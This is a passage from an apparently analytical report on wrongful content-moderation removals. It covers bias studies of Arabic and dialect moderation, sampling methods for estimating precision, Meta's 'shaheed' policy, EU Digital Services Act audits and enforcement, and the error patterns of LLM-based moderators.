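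The study doesn't show that 60 percent of Facebook's Arabic removals were wrong. People who felt wronged had more reason to reply, and 93 percent of respondents called Facebook "highly biased". Most of the posts concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the annotators may have shared the posters' sympathies. The study also didn't compare these posts with posts in another language. It is better evidence that Facebook and many Arabic speakers read the same rules differently.

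The gap between 60 and 71 percent also shows why labellers need a precise question. Asking whether a post broke the rule is different from asking whether the labeller would have removed it, and answers to the second question vary between groups. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how different people judged the same comments. The predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 33 percent for women and 30 percent for men. It was 39 percent for Asian participants and 35 percent for Black participants, both higher than for white participants. Women and Asian participants did not rate the comments as more toxic than others did, but they were more willing to remove them.

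A panel of labellers drawn from a minority will not necessarily side with the people whose posts were removed. A platform should choose labellers who understand the language, ask them only whether a post breaks the rule, and publish how often they disagreed.

### Testing with matched posts

Testing with matched posts avoids much of the argument over how to label posts. A tester takes a sentence, changes only the dialect or the group it mentions, and checks whether the software's output changes. If the change doesn't affect whether the post breaks the rule, it shouldn't affect the output either.

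Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services this way in 2024. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, supply these services to other companies. The researchers replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, using 25,738 pairs built from simple templates and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. The services scored how hateful each sentence was on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 compared with its counterpart, but terms for Latino people scored slightly lower than "white" in most of the tests. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

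One likely cause is the training data. In the collection of real posts, labellers had marked 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral terms for these groups as hate speech. A classifier trained on similar data can score well by treating the terms themselves as signs of hate speech, and will then flag people who use them to describe themselves.

In another kind of pair, both sentences contain the same word but only one is abusive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives an example from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. One sentence insults someone as "a queer like you", and the other reads "We fought hard for queer rights." Software that reacts only to the word will treat both sentences the same way and get one of them wrong.

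Matched posts can show that software treats a dialect or a group differently, but not how many real posts it removes as a result, because a difference in score changes the outcome only for posts near the threshold. Testers also need to query the software many times, which is possible with a commercial service but not with the systems that Facebook or TikTok run internally. Posting test sentences from ordinary accounts is a poor substitute. When Magdy and colleagues reposted ten of the removed Arabic posts from a new account, Facebook banned the account the next day.

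Hartmann and colleagues also ran the services on posts that other researchers had already labelled, and some of the results were very poor. In one set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, Google's service classed 385 as toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. That dataset was partly machine-generated, but in a large set of human-written comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58 percent of the harmless posts, compared with 7.5 percent for Amazon's. These datasets contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. Their false positive rates are informative, but precision would be much lower on a real platform, where violations are rare.

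The researchers then read a sample of the mistakes. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27 percent of the sampled false positives for Microsoft's service and 20 percent for Amazon's. Dialect accounted for 5 to 7 percent at every service except Google's, where it was 1 percent. The researchers also thought that between 2 and 13 percent of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were hateful after all, so a standard test set can make software look somewhat worse than it is.

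Errors can also take the form of extra delay. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a paired study of posts that mix languages, warns that sending more of these posts to human review could burden the communities that write this way. A platform could wrongly remove fewer posts by bilingual users but make those users wait longer than everyone else, so it should also compare review rates between groups.

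None of these studies gives a current error rate for a large platform. Magdy and colleagues examined real removals, but from 2021, while Hartmann and colleagues tested services that a platform may combine with human review and its own thresholds.

### How many removals a platform would have to check

If precision is about 95 percent, estimating it to within 2 points with 95 percent confidence takes

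n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

randomly chosen removals, or about 460 in round numbers. Separate estimates for 24 official languages and 10 policy areas would mean 240 groups and about 110,000 labels.

Facebook and Instagram together receive about that many complaints in a day and a half. Labelling the posts at a minute each would take roughly 1,800 hours, or about a year for one full-time reviewer. Difficult posts take longer, and having three people judge each one would triple the work, but a very large platform could still afford it. Finding qualified labellers in every language is probably harder than paying them.

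The total would also be lower in practice, because small groups need smaller samples. If a platform made only 600 removals in one language under one rule, about 260 labels would give the same margin.

A platform could start by checking far fewer removals, 50 in each group or 12,000 in all, and investigating any group with at least eight mistakes. This screen would catch nearly every group with 60 percent precision. If all 240 groups actually had 95 percent precision, it would wrongly flag fewer than one on average. However, it is worse at finding milder problems and would miss about half of the groups with 85 percent precision.

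With so many groups, some will seem to have high error rates by chance. Even in the full exercise, about 12 of the 240 estimates would be off by more than 2 points. A platform should draw a second sample before concluding, for example, that its Estonian harassment classifier is broken.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

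BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. Meta's software also proactively detected potentially violating posts far more often in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The missing classifier and the recent loss of Hebrew-speaking staff led Meta to miss more violations in Hebrew.

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because they were trained on the work of reviewers who did not know it well. Meta may also have sent posts to moderators who spoke a different dialect. On the busiest days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and there were too few reviewers in either language. A contractor also added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an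 armed group. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to one of Islam's holiest mosques.

BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. It saw Meta's internal data but published no error rates, because the data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure. No one knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules, so BSR could adjust for the number of speakers but not for differences in what they posted. Its finding is therefore stronger evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

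The comparison also shows that a language may have few wrongful removals because the software does not work in it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites an earlier BSR assessment, which found that before 2018 Facebook had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It also cites Amnesty International's finding that Meta failed to deal properly with content targeting Tigrayans in Ethiopia. In both cases, the people most exposed spoke languages that the moderation systems served least.

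In its last update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four completed by September 2022. In November 2024, three and a half years after the fighting, it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta said it expected this to reduce errors but published no measurement of whether it had. It took no further action on recommendations to explain strikes more specifically and to track how common hate speech is against each protected group. It said other work took priority.

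### When the rule itself is the problem

People often translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", but it can also refer to a soldier, an accident victim or someone who died in a natural disaster. In some communities it is a personal name. Meta removed any post that used the word about someone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated every such use as praise. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

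A precision test could easily have missed this. If a journalist used the word in a neutral report about a listed person, the post broke Meta's rule, because the usual news reporting exception did not apply. A checker who followed the rule would have marked the removal as correct, so precision in Arabic could have been close to 100 percent while Meta removed a great deal of ordinary speech. Asking Arabic speakers whether the removed posts praised terrorists would have been a better test of the rule.

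Meta began to reconsider the policy in 2020 but could not agree internally on a replacement. It consulted the Board in February 2023, and in March 2024 the Board called for an end to the blanket ban. In July 2024, Meta announced in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* that it would follow the recommendation in full. It would remove a post containing the term only if the post broke another rule or included one of three signals of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

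Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's data team found a 19.5 percent increase in daily posts containing the word after the change, counting only posts with over 50,000 views. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many posts Meta had been removing. News events also affect how often people use the word, and the figure leaves out posts by ordinary users with small audiences.

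Meta responded to the breast cancer case faster. The Board ruled in January 2021, and Meta introduced better detection of text in images that July. The subject was easy to define and the rule already allowed the posts, so Meta could improve the software without first deciding what to permit.

### How appeals hide unequal errors

Overturn rates can hide a difference in error rates between languages if users of one language appeal less often. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 removals in each of two languages, of which 500 are wrong in the first and 2,000 in the second. If users appeal 40 percent of the wrongful removals in the first language but only 10 percent in the second, and all these appeals succeed, the platform will reverse 200 removals in each. Both languages will have an overturn rate of 2 percent, although the second has four times as many wrongful removals.

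Such differences are plausible, since people may not appeal if the form is in a language they read poorly or if they expect nobody to understand the post. A high overturn rate can also mislead. Meta's overturn rate for Facebook posts was about four times as high in Maltese as in Slovenian, which could mean that its software is worse at Maltese or that people who post in Maltese are more persistent in appealing.

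Poor review of appeals can hide the problem even when people do appeal. Of the users who sent their posts to Magdy and colleagues, 67 percent had appealed, but only 16, or 3.6 percent of the sample, had got the restriction on their account lifted. Someone who counted errors by successful appeals would have found few, although most of the annotators considered the posts permissible. The sample probably understates how often appeals succeed, because people whose appeals worked had less reason to complain to researchers.

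Users who don't appeal may also keep the penalty. BSR found that wrongful strikes from May 2021 stayed on the accounts of people who had not contested the removals. If members of one group appeal less often, they will accumulate more strikes from the same number of wrongful removals, and may lose their accounts for what looks like repeated misconduct.

### What the law makes platforms report

Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram broke down their accuracy figures by all 24 official EU languages, as the DSA requires. The Commission could fix this by enforcing the existing rules, although a breakdown by subject would be more useful for a mostly visual service such as Pinterest.

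The requirement does affect what Meta publishes. When the Oversight Board asked in 2024 for classifier results that outsiders could compare across languages, Meta replied that it did not intend to collect and share this data. Yet it publishes general accuracy figures for Maltese and Slovenian because European law requires it to. The Act does not require figures for Arabic, the language at the centre of both the BSR review and the shaheed case.

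No law obliges platforms to publish error rates for affected groups. The reporting template calls for a description of how error rates differ between groups, but a platform can satisfy this with a vague paragraph.

### Why data on groups are hard to hold

To find out whether it wrongly removes more posts by Muslim or gay users, a platform would have to know or guess which users belong to those groups. The GDPR generally forbids processing such sensitive data, with exceptions like those for automated decisions. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers sensitive facts that could be inferred from other data, so a platform cannot avoid it by estimating users' ethnicity from their names.

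The EDPB has accepted that content moderation serves a substantial public interest, but it was discussing decisions about posts. A platform would be rash to treat this as permission to keep a register of its users' religions. Such a register would be dangerous because hackers could steal it and governments could demand it.

A platform can make many useful comparisons by sorting posts instead of people, by dialect, by subject or by the group they mention. Moderators already read these posts, and the platform would not have to build a profile of anyone. Some posts will still reveal something sensitive about the people who wrote them, so the platform needs a lawful basis and should publish only totals. Testing with invented matched sentences requires no personal data. Researchers can also ask volunteers for their details, as Magdy and colleagues did, although volunteers are not a random sample.

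Sorting posts by their words can miss errors that fall on a particular group. If hostile users organise to report every post by disabled people, for instance, those people may lose posts that never mention disability. Detecting that pattern requires information about who wrote the posts, which is probably safest to collect with their consent.

### What researchers can obtain under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data that very large platforms do not publish. Researchers apply through the national regulator where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Those risks include harm to freedom of expression and to non-discrimination, so a study of whether wrongful removals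 affect some groups more than others should qualify. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025.

A researcher could ask for 460 randomly chosen removals in one language under one rule, with the full posts, the software's scores and the results of any appeals. Speakers of the language could then relabel the posts. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if the platform does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Removed posts may no longer exist by the time a request succeeds, so asking for a sample of future removals might be better.

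Article 40 also covers data that are already public, but these are much less useful for this purpose. Meta describes its Content Library, a research tool, as covering public content "circulating on our platforms". Researchers could use the Library to show that more posts containing "shaheed" reached large audiences after the rule changed, but they could not use it to sample the posts that Meta took down, because those no longer circulate.

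Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers to getting access under Article 40, and the Commission fined X partly for restricting researchers' access to data. Even if platforms cooperated fully, university teams could not realistically produce estimates for 240 groups every six months. They would do better to recheck a small part of each platform's sample and study the languages that the official breakdown leaves out.

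## What audits and regulators do about over-removal

Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, and only for people who appeal. The DSA also requires very large platforms each year to assess the risks their services create, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. These duties concern the whole system, and in principle they could catch the systematic errors that appeals miss, because a platform has to look for risks whether or not anyone complains.

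### What a risk assessment has to cover

The systemic risks in Article 34 include, in Peers's summary, the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections and public health. The rights listed in the Article include freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Platforms must consider how their moderation systems and the enforcement of their terms influence each risk, taking regional and linguistic differences into account. If Facebook's software removes far more innocent posts in Maltese than in Slovenian, Facebook should include that difference in its risk assessment.

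Platforms must also consider how severe and how probable each risk is. For wrongful removal, the probability is the false positive rate. A platform probably cannot assess this risk properly without at least estimating that rate, but the Article does not expressly require a numerical estimate.

Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators and the Commission coordinate their work, notes in its second report on systemic risks that platforms must pay particular attention to how these measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A platform that lowers its removal threshold to catch more hate speech should therefore consider how many more posts it will wrongly remove. The Article's own list of possible measures is less balanced. It includes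 faster removal of reported hate speech, for example, but no accuracy target.

### What platforms and the Board write about

Instagram's first risk assessment treated over-enforcement as a risk, at least for political content. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Meta's indicators for this risk relied on experimental classifiers that the company had not calibrated uniformly. They also found no formal link between the risks in the assessment and the removals in Instagram's transparency reports, and no figures showing whether Meta's countermeasures worked. Readers therefore could not tell whether over-removal had increased or decreased since the previous year.

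Later assessments do not seem to have improved much. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared how the first two rounds of assessments covered risks to elections and public debate, where wrongful removals can do particular damage. It found no substantive change in how platforms understood and addressed those risks.

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that child safety dominated this year's risk assessments and audits. They traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Wrongful removal was not among them, but the journalists chose the topics, so the filings may still address it. Some platforms had also yet to publish.

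The Board's report has a similar emphasis. It devotes about two pages to freedom of expression and about eleven to illegal content, and its introduction discusses children separately. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis. A bigger limitation is that the Board only describes what platforms say they do, without singling out any practice as good, and it states that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticised the Board's first report on these grounds, as largely a descriptive compilation that failed to deliver the risk-based approach the DSA sets out.

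In November the European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted its work plan for 2027. The plan has three thematic priorities: protecting minors; strengthening consumer protection and tackling illegal content; and increasing trust in the information space. The Board reaffirms its commitment to freedom of expression in the plan, but none of the priorities is about over-removal.

### What auditors check

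Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet their duties under the act, including those on terms of service (Article 14), transparency reports (Article 15) and internal complaints (Article 20). If the auditor finds a failure, it recommends changes, and the platform must either make them or explain why not.

Auditors could test for wrongful removals directly, because the Commission's rules on audits allow them to test a platform's algorithms. Checking the sample of 1,800 removals described earlier would be a small job for a large accountancy firm. In the first audit cycle, however, auditors mostly examined paperwork for systemic risk. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), they checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, whether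 they had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether their policies broadly matched the DSA's formal requirements. A platform could pass all these checks even if a tenth of its removals were wrongful.

The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some published audit reports contain compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves. An auditor might therefore approve an accuracy figure because the platform calculated it as it said it would, even if the method misses most of the mistakes.

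Sekwenz and colleagues report that Ernst & Young's 2024 audit of Instagram judged Meta's moderation systems largely adequate. However, the auditors noted that Instagram had no fully standard process for reconciling its transparency reports with its entries in the Transparency Database. This finding was useful because the two sources differed by millions of closed accounts. Reconciling these records would establish how many accounts Instagram closed, but not how many it should have left open.

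The second cycle looks much harsher. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 platforms with a negative overall opinion, one with a positive opinion and one with a positive opinion with comments. The main reason is that a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) reported that its auditor, Ernst & Young, found that five of its services met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 percent, with about 70 obligations per service. If a service had a 94 percent chance of meeting each obligation independently, it would have only about a 1 percent chance of meeting all 70. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a platform from its overall opinion, and would learn more from the conclusions on individual obligations.

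The accountancy firm KPMG, which itself audits platforms, compared the second-cycle audit reports and found that the share of negative conclusions had fallen from 11 to 6 percent. Content moderation duties received the most negative conclusions, especially the duties on internal complaints (Article 20), on "trusted flaggers" whose reports get priority (Article 22), and on misuse of the system (Article 23). Auditors therefore often found fault with the internal complaints procedure, which is supposed to correct wrongful removals. However, a negative conclusion on Article 20 does not show how many valid appeals a platform rejected, because the failure might be a missing link or a late reply.

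Someone in a dispute with a platform can look up the auditor's conclusions. For example, the audit report that X (2025) published summarises the conclusion on each part of each Article and describes the tests behind it in an appendix. The relevant provisions are Article 14(4) on proportionate enforcement, Article 15(1)(e) on accuracy figures, and Article 20(4) and (6) on reversing mistakes and on human involvement. The description of the tests matters most, because a positive conclusion is weak evidence that reviewers follow a policy if the auditor only read the policy document.

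Auditors have reasons to be cautious, since the platform chooses and pays them. In the first cycle, X was the only company to receive negative opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, and it later replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other auditors have presumably noticed. FTI also audits Pornhub, which it has now rated non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. In four cases where the Commission was already investigating a platform's handling of systemic risks, the auditors declined to give an opinion. This is understandable, but it means the audits provided the least information about the platforms that most concerned the regulator.

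### What the Commission has acted on

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. It can then open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, which the platform can answer. A case ends with a fine, commitments that the Commission makes binding, or no further action.

The table below sorts these steps by their main subject. It combines the European Commission's list, which runs to 6 November 2026, with later announcements. Facebook and Instagram count once when the Commission acted against both together. "Missed harm" includes illegal products and scams that a platform failed to deal with.

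| Step | Missed harm | Appeals, among other subjects | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings opened | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Preliminary findings | 4 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| Binding commitments | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fines | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The European Commission has not yet found, even provisionally, that a platform removed too much. Its case over Meta's appeal form, which ended in commitments on 30 November, came closest. The Commission described that case as important for users' freedom of expression. The other case in the second column, against AliExpress, was mainly about illegal products, though it also covered complaint handling and other subjects.

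The classification involves some judgement. Most of the cases under "neither" concern children's safety or addictive design, and a reader could reasonably classify those as missed harms too. With that change, 12 of the 16 preliminary findings would be about failing to protect users from harm, and one would still be about appeals.

The Commission issued its first fine on 5 December 2025, charging X 120 million euros for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of adverts, and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The data restrictions have some bearing on wrongful removals, since outsiders need data to find them. The Commission then fined Temu 200 million euros in May 2026 and AliExpress 550 million in July, both over illegal products. Of the 870 million euros in fines so far, 750 million (86 percent) were for failures to deal with harm, and none were for wrongful removals.

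Three fines are too few to show a settled policy. Failures to remove illegal products are probably also easier to prove, because a regulator can buy a toy and test it, whereas the evidence of a wrongful removal is a post that outsiders can no longer see. But a platform's lawyers will look at which failures have led to fines. Setting the same maximum fine for careless removal and careless inaction does little to balance the two if companies are only fined for inaction.

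Two recent preliminary findings add to the pressure to remove. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission says Temu did too little to reduce the risk of illegal products. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission says millions of these adverts were seen billions of times in the EU, and that Meta did not properly assess how severe or likely the risk was. Meta had identified the problem, but it remained largely unchanged over four annual risk assessments.

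The Commission seems right to pursue this, since people are losing their savings. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, train reviewers better and detect scams proactively, among other things. None of its examples would check how many honest advertisers Meta's software blocks by mistake. Camille Hanson was wrongly banned for fraud and deception, and a company under pressure to catch more fraudsters could easily make more mistakes like that. Verification and better training might reduce both missed scams and wrongful bans, but stricter automatic detection alone probably would not.

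One open case could lead to a finding on excessive restriction. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission is still investigating the visibility of political content on Meta's services. This part of the case concerns Meta's deliberate policy of showing political posts to fewer people, so even a finding against Meta might not address the accuracy of its software.

### What national regulators have done

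National regulators are closer to individual complaints than the Commission is. The complaints Germany's regulator receives most often are about restrictions without adequate reasons. In July 2026, it preliminarily found that eBay had broken several rules, including the duty to explain restrictions to users. This addresses restricted users' problems more directly than most of the Commission's actions, though it concerns missing explanations rather than mistaken decisions.

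Ireland matters most, because Meta, TikTok, X and Google all have their EU base there. In late 2025 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, began investigating X's complaint system. It is examining whether the system is easy to find and use, which would help people whose posts X removed. But it is also examining whether people can appeal when they report a post for breaking X's terms and X leaves it up. The regulator evidently thinks Article 20 may cover such reports, as the dispute bodies do, although the article's wording suggests otherwise. In its investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn, it is examining only whether people can easily report illegal content.

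National regulators also have limited powers, because only the Commission can enforce the duties of very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. A national regulator can pursue Meta for not explaining a removal, but if the underlying problem is a classifier that misreads one dialect, the Commission would have to address it through those duties.

### Whether good procedure is enough

Defenders of the present approach argue that regulators should not second-guess individual decisions about speech. According to heise online, the DSA does not regulate how platforms handle individual pieces of content, and leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal. This is sensible because the Commission is the EU's executive, and the power to fine a platform for removing particular posts would also let it decide which posts deserved to stay up. To avoid fines, a platform might protect posts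 that the Commission liked. The regulator is safer ensuring that users get reasons and a fair appeal, and leaving the decision about each post to reviewers, dispute bodies and courts.

The objection is that good procedure does little to reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a platform wrongly removes a million posts a year and one in ten users appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 900,000 posts stay down. If a better appeal form raises the success rate from 60 to 90 percent, the platform restores 30,000 more posts. Reducing wrongful removals by a tenth would prevent 100,000 mistakes, including many affecting people who would never have appealed.

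In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) argues that enforcement should include targets for how well user safety tools work, and that platforms should define the metrics they use for each risk instead of listing their policies. The article is about protecting users from harmful design, but its reasoning also applies to wrongful removals. If a company has to show that its reporting tool works, it could also have to show that its removals are accurate.

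The argument against second-guessing is a convincing reason to keep the Commission away from individual posts. It is a much weaker argument against error targets, because the Commission could ask how many removals in a random sample were wrong without ruling on any particular post. The Commission already reasons this way about missed harm. In the scam case, it relied on the scale of the problem and Meta's failure to reduce it.

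Someone would still have to label the sample, and people agree more easily about scams than about slurs or satire. If a fine depended on whether precision was 94 or 96 percent, Meta and the Commission would still argue about borderline posts. An error budget like the one Agarwal and colleagues propose would avoid most of these disputes, because each platform would set its own target and independent reviewers could label the posts. The Commission can arguably already use Article 34 to demand that platforms measure their wrongful removals, since it faulted Meta for not properly assessing the probability of scams. A duty to publish a target would be easier to defend if the law stated it.

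### How an affected group can use the system

Suppose an association of queer artists in Germany finds that its members keep losing their Instagram accounts. Under Article 53 of the DSA, users can complain to the regulator in the country where they live, or have a qualifying non-profit organisation complain on their behalf. The German regulator would assess the complaint and could pass it to Ireland, where Meta is based. Neither regulator's role is to settle individual disputes, so members who want their accounts back may want to file internal complaints with Meta at the same time. Filing these through a qualifying organisation has a small advantage, because Article 86 requires platforms to prioritise internal complaints that such organisations bring for users.

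The complaint should allege a breach of a duty, not just a series of bad decisions, such as explanations that don't name a rule (Article 17), appeals decided only by software (Article 20), or enforcement that ignores freedom of expression (Article 14). If the errors form a pattern, the group can also write to the Commission and ask whether Meta's risk assessment mentions it. Scott and Jahangir helped build a searchable library of risk assessments and audits that makes this easier to check. The library matches exact words, so the group can search for "over-enforcement", "false positive" and "wrongful" as well as its own name.

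Good evidence would include, for each case:

- a copy of the post or profile, and the platform's explanation
- the dates of the restriction, the appeal and the answer
- similar posts by other people that the platform left up
- any ruling by a dispute body, and whether the platform followed it

Reasoned rulings are the most valuable. A single default decision proves little, but fifty would be good evidence that the platform does not cooperate with dispute bodies. Rulings can also affect more than the individual complaint, because the Board draws on dispute bodies' observations when it prepares its yearly report on systemic risks.

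The group's cases cannot show how common the mistakes are, but regulators can find out. Under Article 40, the Commission and the regulator where a very large platform is based can demand the data they need to check compliance, and can make the platform explain how it tests its algorithms. A complaint should therefore ask them to obtain the platform's internal accuracy audits for the relevant language or rule. Meta says in its reports that it regularly carries out such audits, so it could not easily reply that the data do not exist.

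The group can also try to change the law by responding to the European Commission's call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which is open to anyone from 4 December 2026 to 22 January 2027. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, the subjects include internal complaints, dispute bodies and the reporting of illegal content, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The announcement does not mention error rates, risk assessments or audits, but its list is not exhaustive.

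Two days earlier, the Commission had met platforms and national regulators to discuss the quality of their moderation data. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the discussion covered formats, category labels and inconsistencies between the Transparency Database and the transparency reports. Platforms could fix all of these problems and still not count their wrongful removals. Anyone who wants the evaluation to consider error targets should probably raise the subject themselves and explain which figures they needed and could not get.

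## How language models change moderation errors

Platforms are starting to use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions about posts and accounts. A language model can read a whole post alongside the rule being applied, so it could avoid some of the mistakes that classifiers make. It also makes mistakes of its own, which are likely to recur because one model may make millions of decisions.

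### From the written rule to a decision

LLM moderation starts with a prompt, which is the text that the model responds to.

1. The platform puts its written rule into the prompt, with definitions, exceptions and sometimes examples.
2. It adds the post and any context it wants the model to consider, such as a caption or earlier messages.
3. The model returns a label, such as "violates" or "allowed", and often a short reason.
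4. Other software reads the label and removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person.

Running a large model on every post would be expensive. A platform can instead use a cheap classifier for the clear cases and send the language model only the posts with middling scores. If 2 percent of 10 million posts get middling scores, the language model processes 200,000. The platform can also use the large model to label a big collection of posts, then train a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce those labels.

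Both methods limit which errors the language model can correct. If it receives only uncertain cases, it cannot correct a mistake like the one in the Al-Shifa case, where Meta's classifiers were highly confident. A smaller model that learns from a larger one also learns the larger model's mistakes.

### Language models and classifiers compared

The main advantage of a language model is that it can use context. In the breast cancer case, a model that can process images could have read the Portuguese heading and applied the exception. But it can use only the context that the platform puts in the prompt. A model given only the second image of the Argentine poem would have had no more context than the moderator did.

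Platforms can also change rules more quickly with a language model. A classifier usually has to be retrained on newly labelled examples, whereas a platform can edit a prompt and apply the new rule the same day. When Meta ended its blanket ban on "shaheed", it could have written the three signals of violence into a prompt, though the model might not have followed the new rule.

Confidence scores are harder to get from a language model than from a classifier. A classifier scores every post, so a platform that is removing too many innocent posts can raise the threshold for removal. If a language model returns only a label, the platform has no threshold to adjust. Engineers can calculate a score from how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no". *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) explains that Google's moderation model ShieldGemma works this way. Engineers still need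 to check the score against labelled posts, because a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80 percent of posts with that score break the rule.

Language models' decisions can also change when the prompt changes but the rule does not. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compared several layouts of the same policy. Two of them had almost the same average accuracy, but one was about five points more accurate on hate speech. Across a million posts, a five-point difference would mean at least 50,000 different decisions under the same policy. Larger models were less sensitive to layout, but it still affected them.

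*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) told four models to adopt each of 16 personality types before judging hate speech. The labels varied with the personality, even though an instruction unrelated to the rule should not affect the decision. Platforms are unlikely to give their models personalities this way, and the study included small models that a large company would probably not rely on.

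A new version of a model may decide borderline posts differently even if the prompt stays the same. A platform that rents its model may have little control over when this happens. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites research that found different models made inconsistent judgments of hate speech. Before switching versions, a platform could run both on the same sample of posts and have people read the ones on which the versions disagree.

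### Strong recall and many false positives

Good language models find most harmful content in standard tests. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested four models on four collections of labelled posts and chats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught at least 92 percent of the harmful content in every collection.

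The labels in those collections combine several rules, so a model can score well without applying any particular one correctly. The researchers therefore wrote three separate rules and asked the models to apply one at a time. The first covered offensive wording, but allowed mild, joking or quoted insults unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. The second covered harmful intent, and the third covered practical instructions for causing harm.

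The table shows results for 20,000 public comments.

| Model | Recall, original labels | Accuracy, wording rule | Recall, wording rule | Recall, intent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 63% | 94% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 58% | 92% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 61% | 83% | 52% |

The wording results imply many false positives. A model's overall accuracy lies between its accuracy on comments that break the rule and its accuracy on comments that don't. GPT-5.2 was right about 94 percent of the comments that broke the rule but only 63 percent of all comments, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 37 percent of the comments that the rule allowed. For Gemini, the minimum is 43 percent.

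Under the intent rule, the models had the opposite problem, and GPT-5.2 missed two thirds of the violations. The models gave too much weight to rude words and too little to hostility, much as older classifiers do.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at posts for which two rules gave opposite answers. When the intent rule conflicted with the instructions rule, the models got both answers right in only 6 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Llama, for example, marked "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" as giving practical instructions, though it gives none. The models did better when wording and intent conflicted. In the collection of 20,000 comments, GPT-5.2 got both answers right for 74 percent of those conflicts. These results cast doubt on whether a platform can change its policy just by rewriting the prompt.

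Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each post on six features, and a formula turned the scores into labels for the separate rules. Five people checked 200 posts, and their majority judgment matched the wording labels 82 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole collection, wrong labels could explain at most about half of GPT-5.2's apparent mistakes on wording. The false positive rates are therefore too uncertain to apply to a real platform, which would also test its prompts and combine the model with other checks.

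### Language models and reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested eight language model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three English slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. For each post, at least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged whether it was used in a reclaimed way. Four systems were general models, such as GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard 3.

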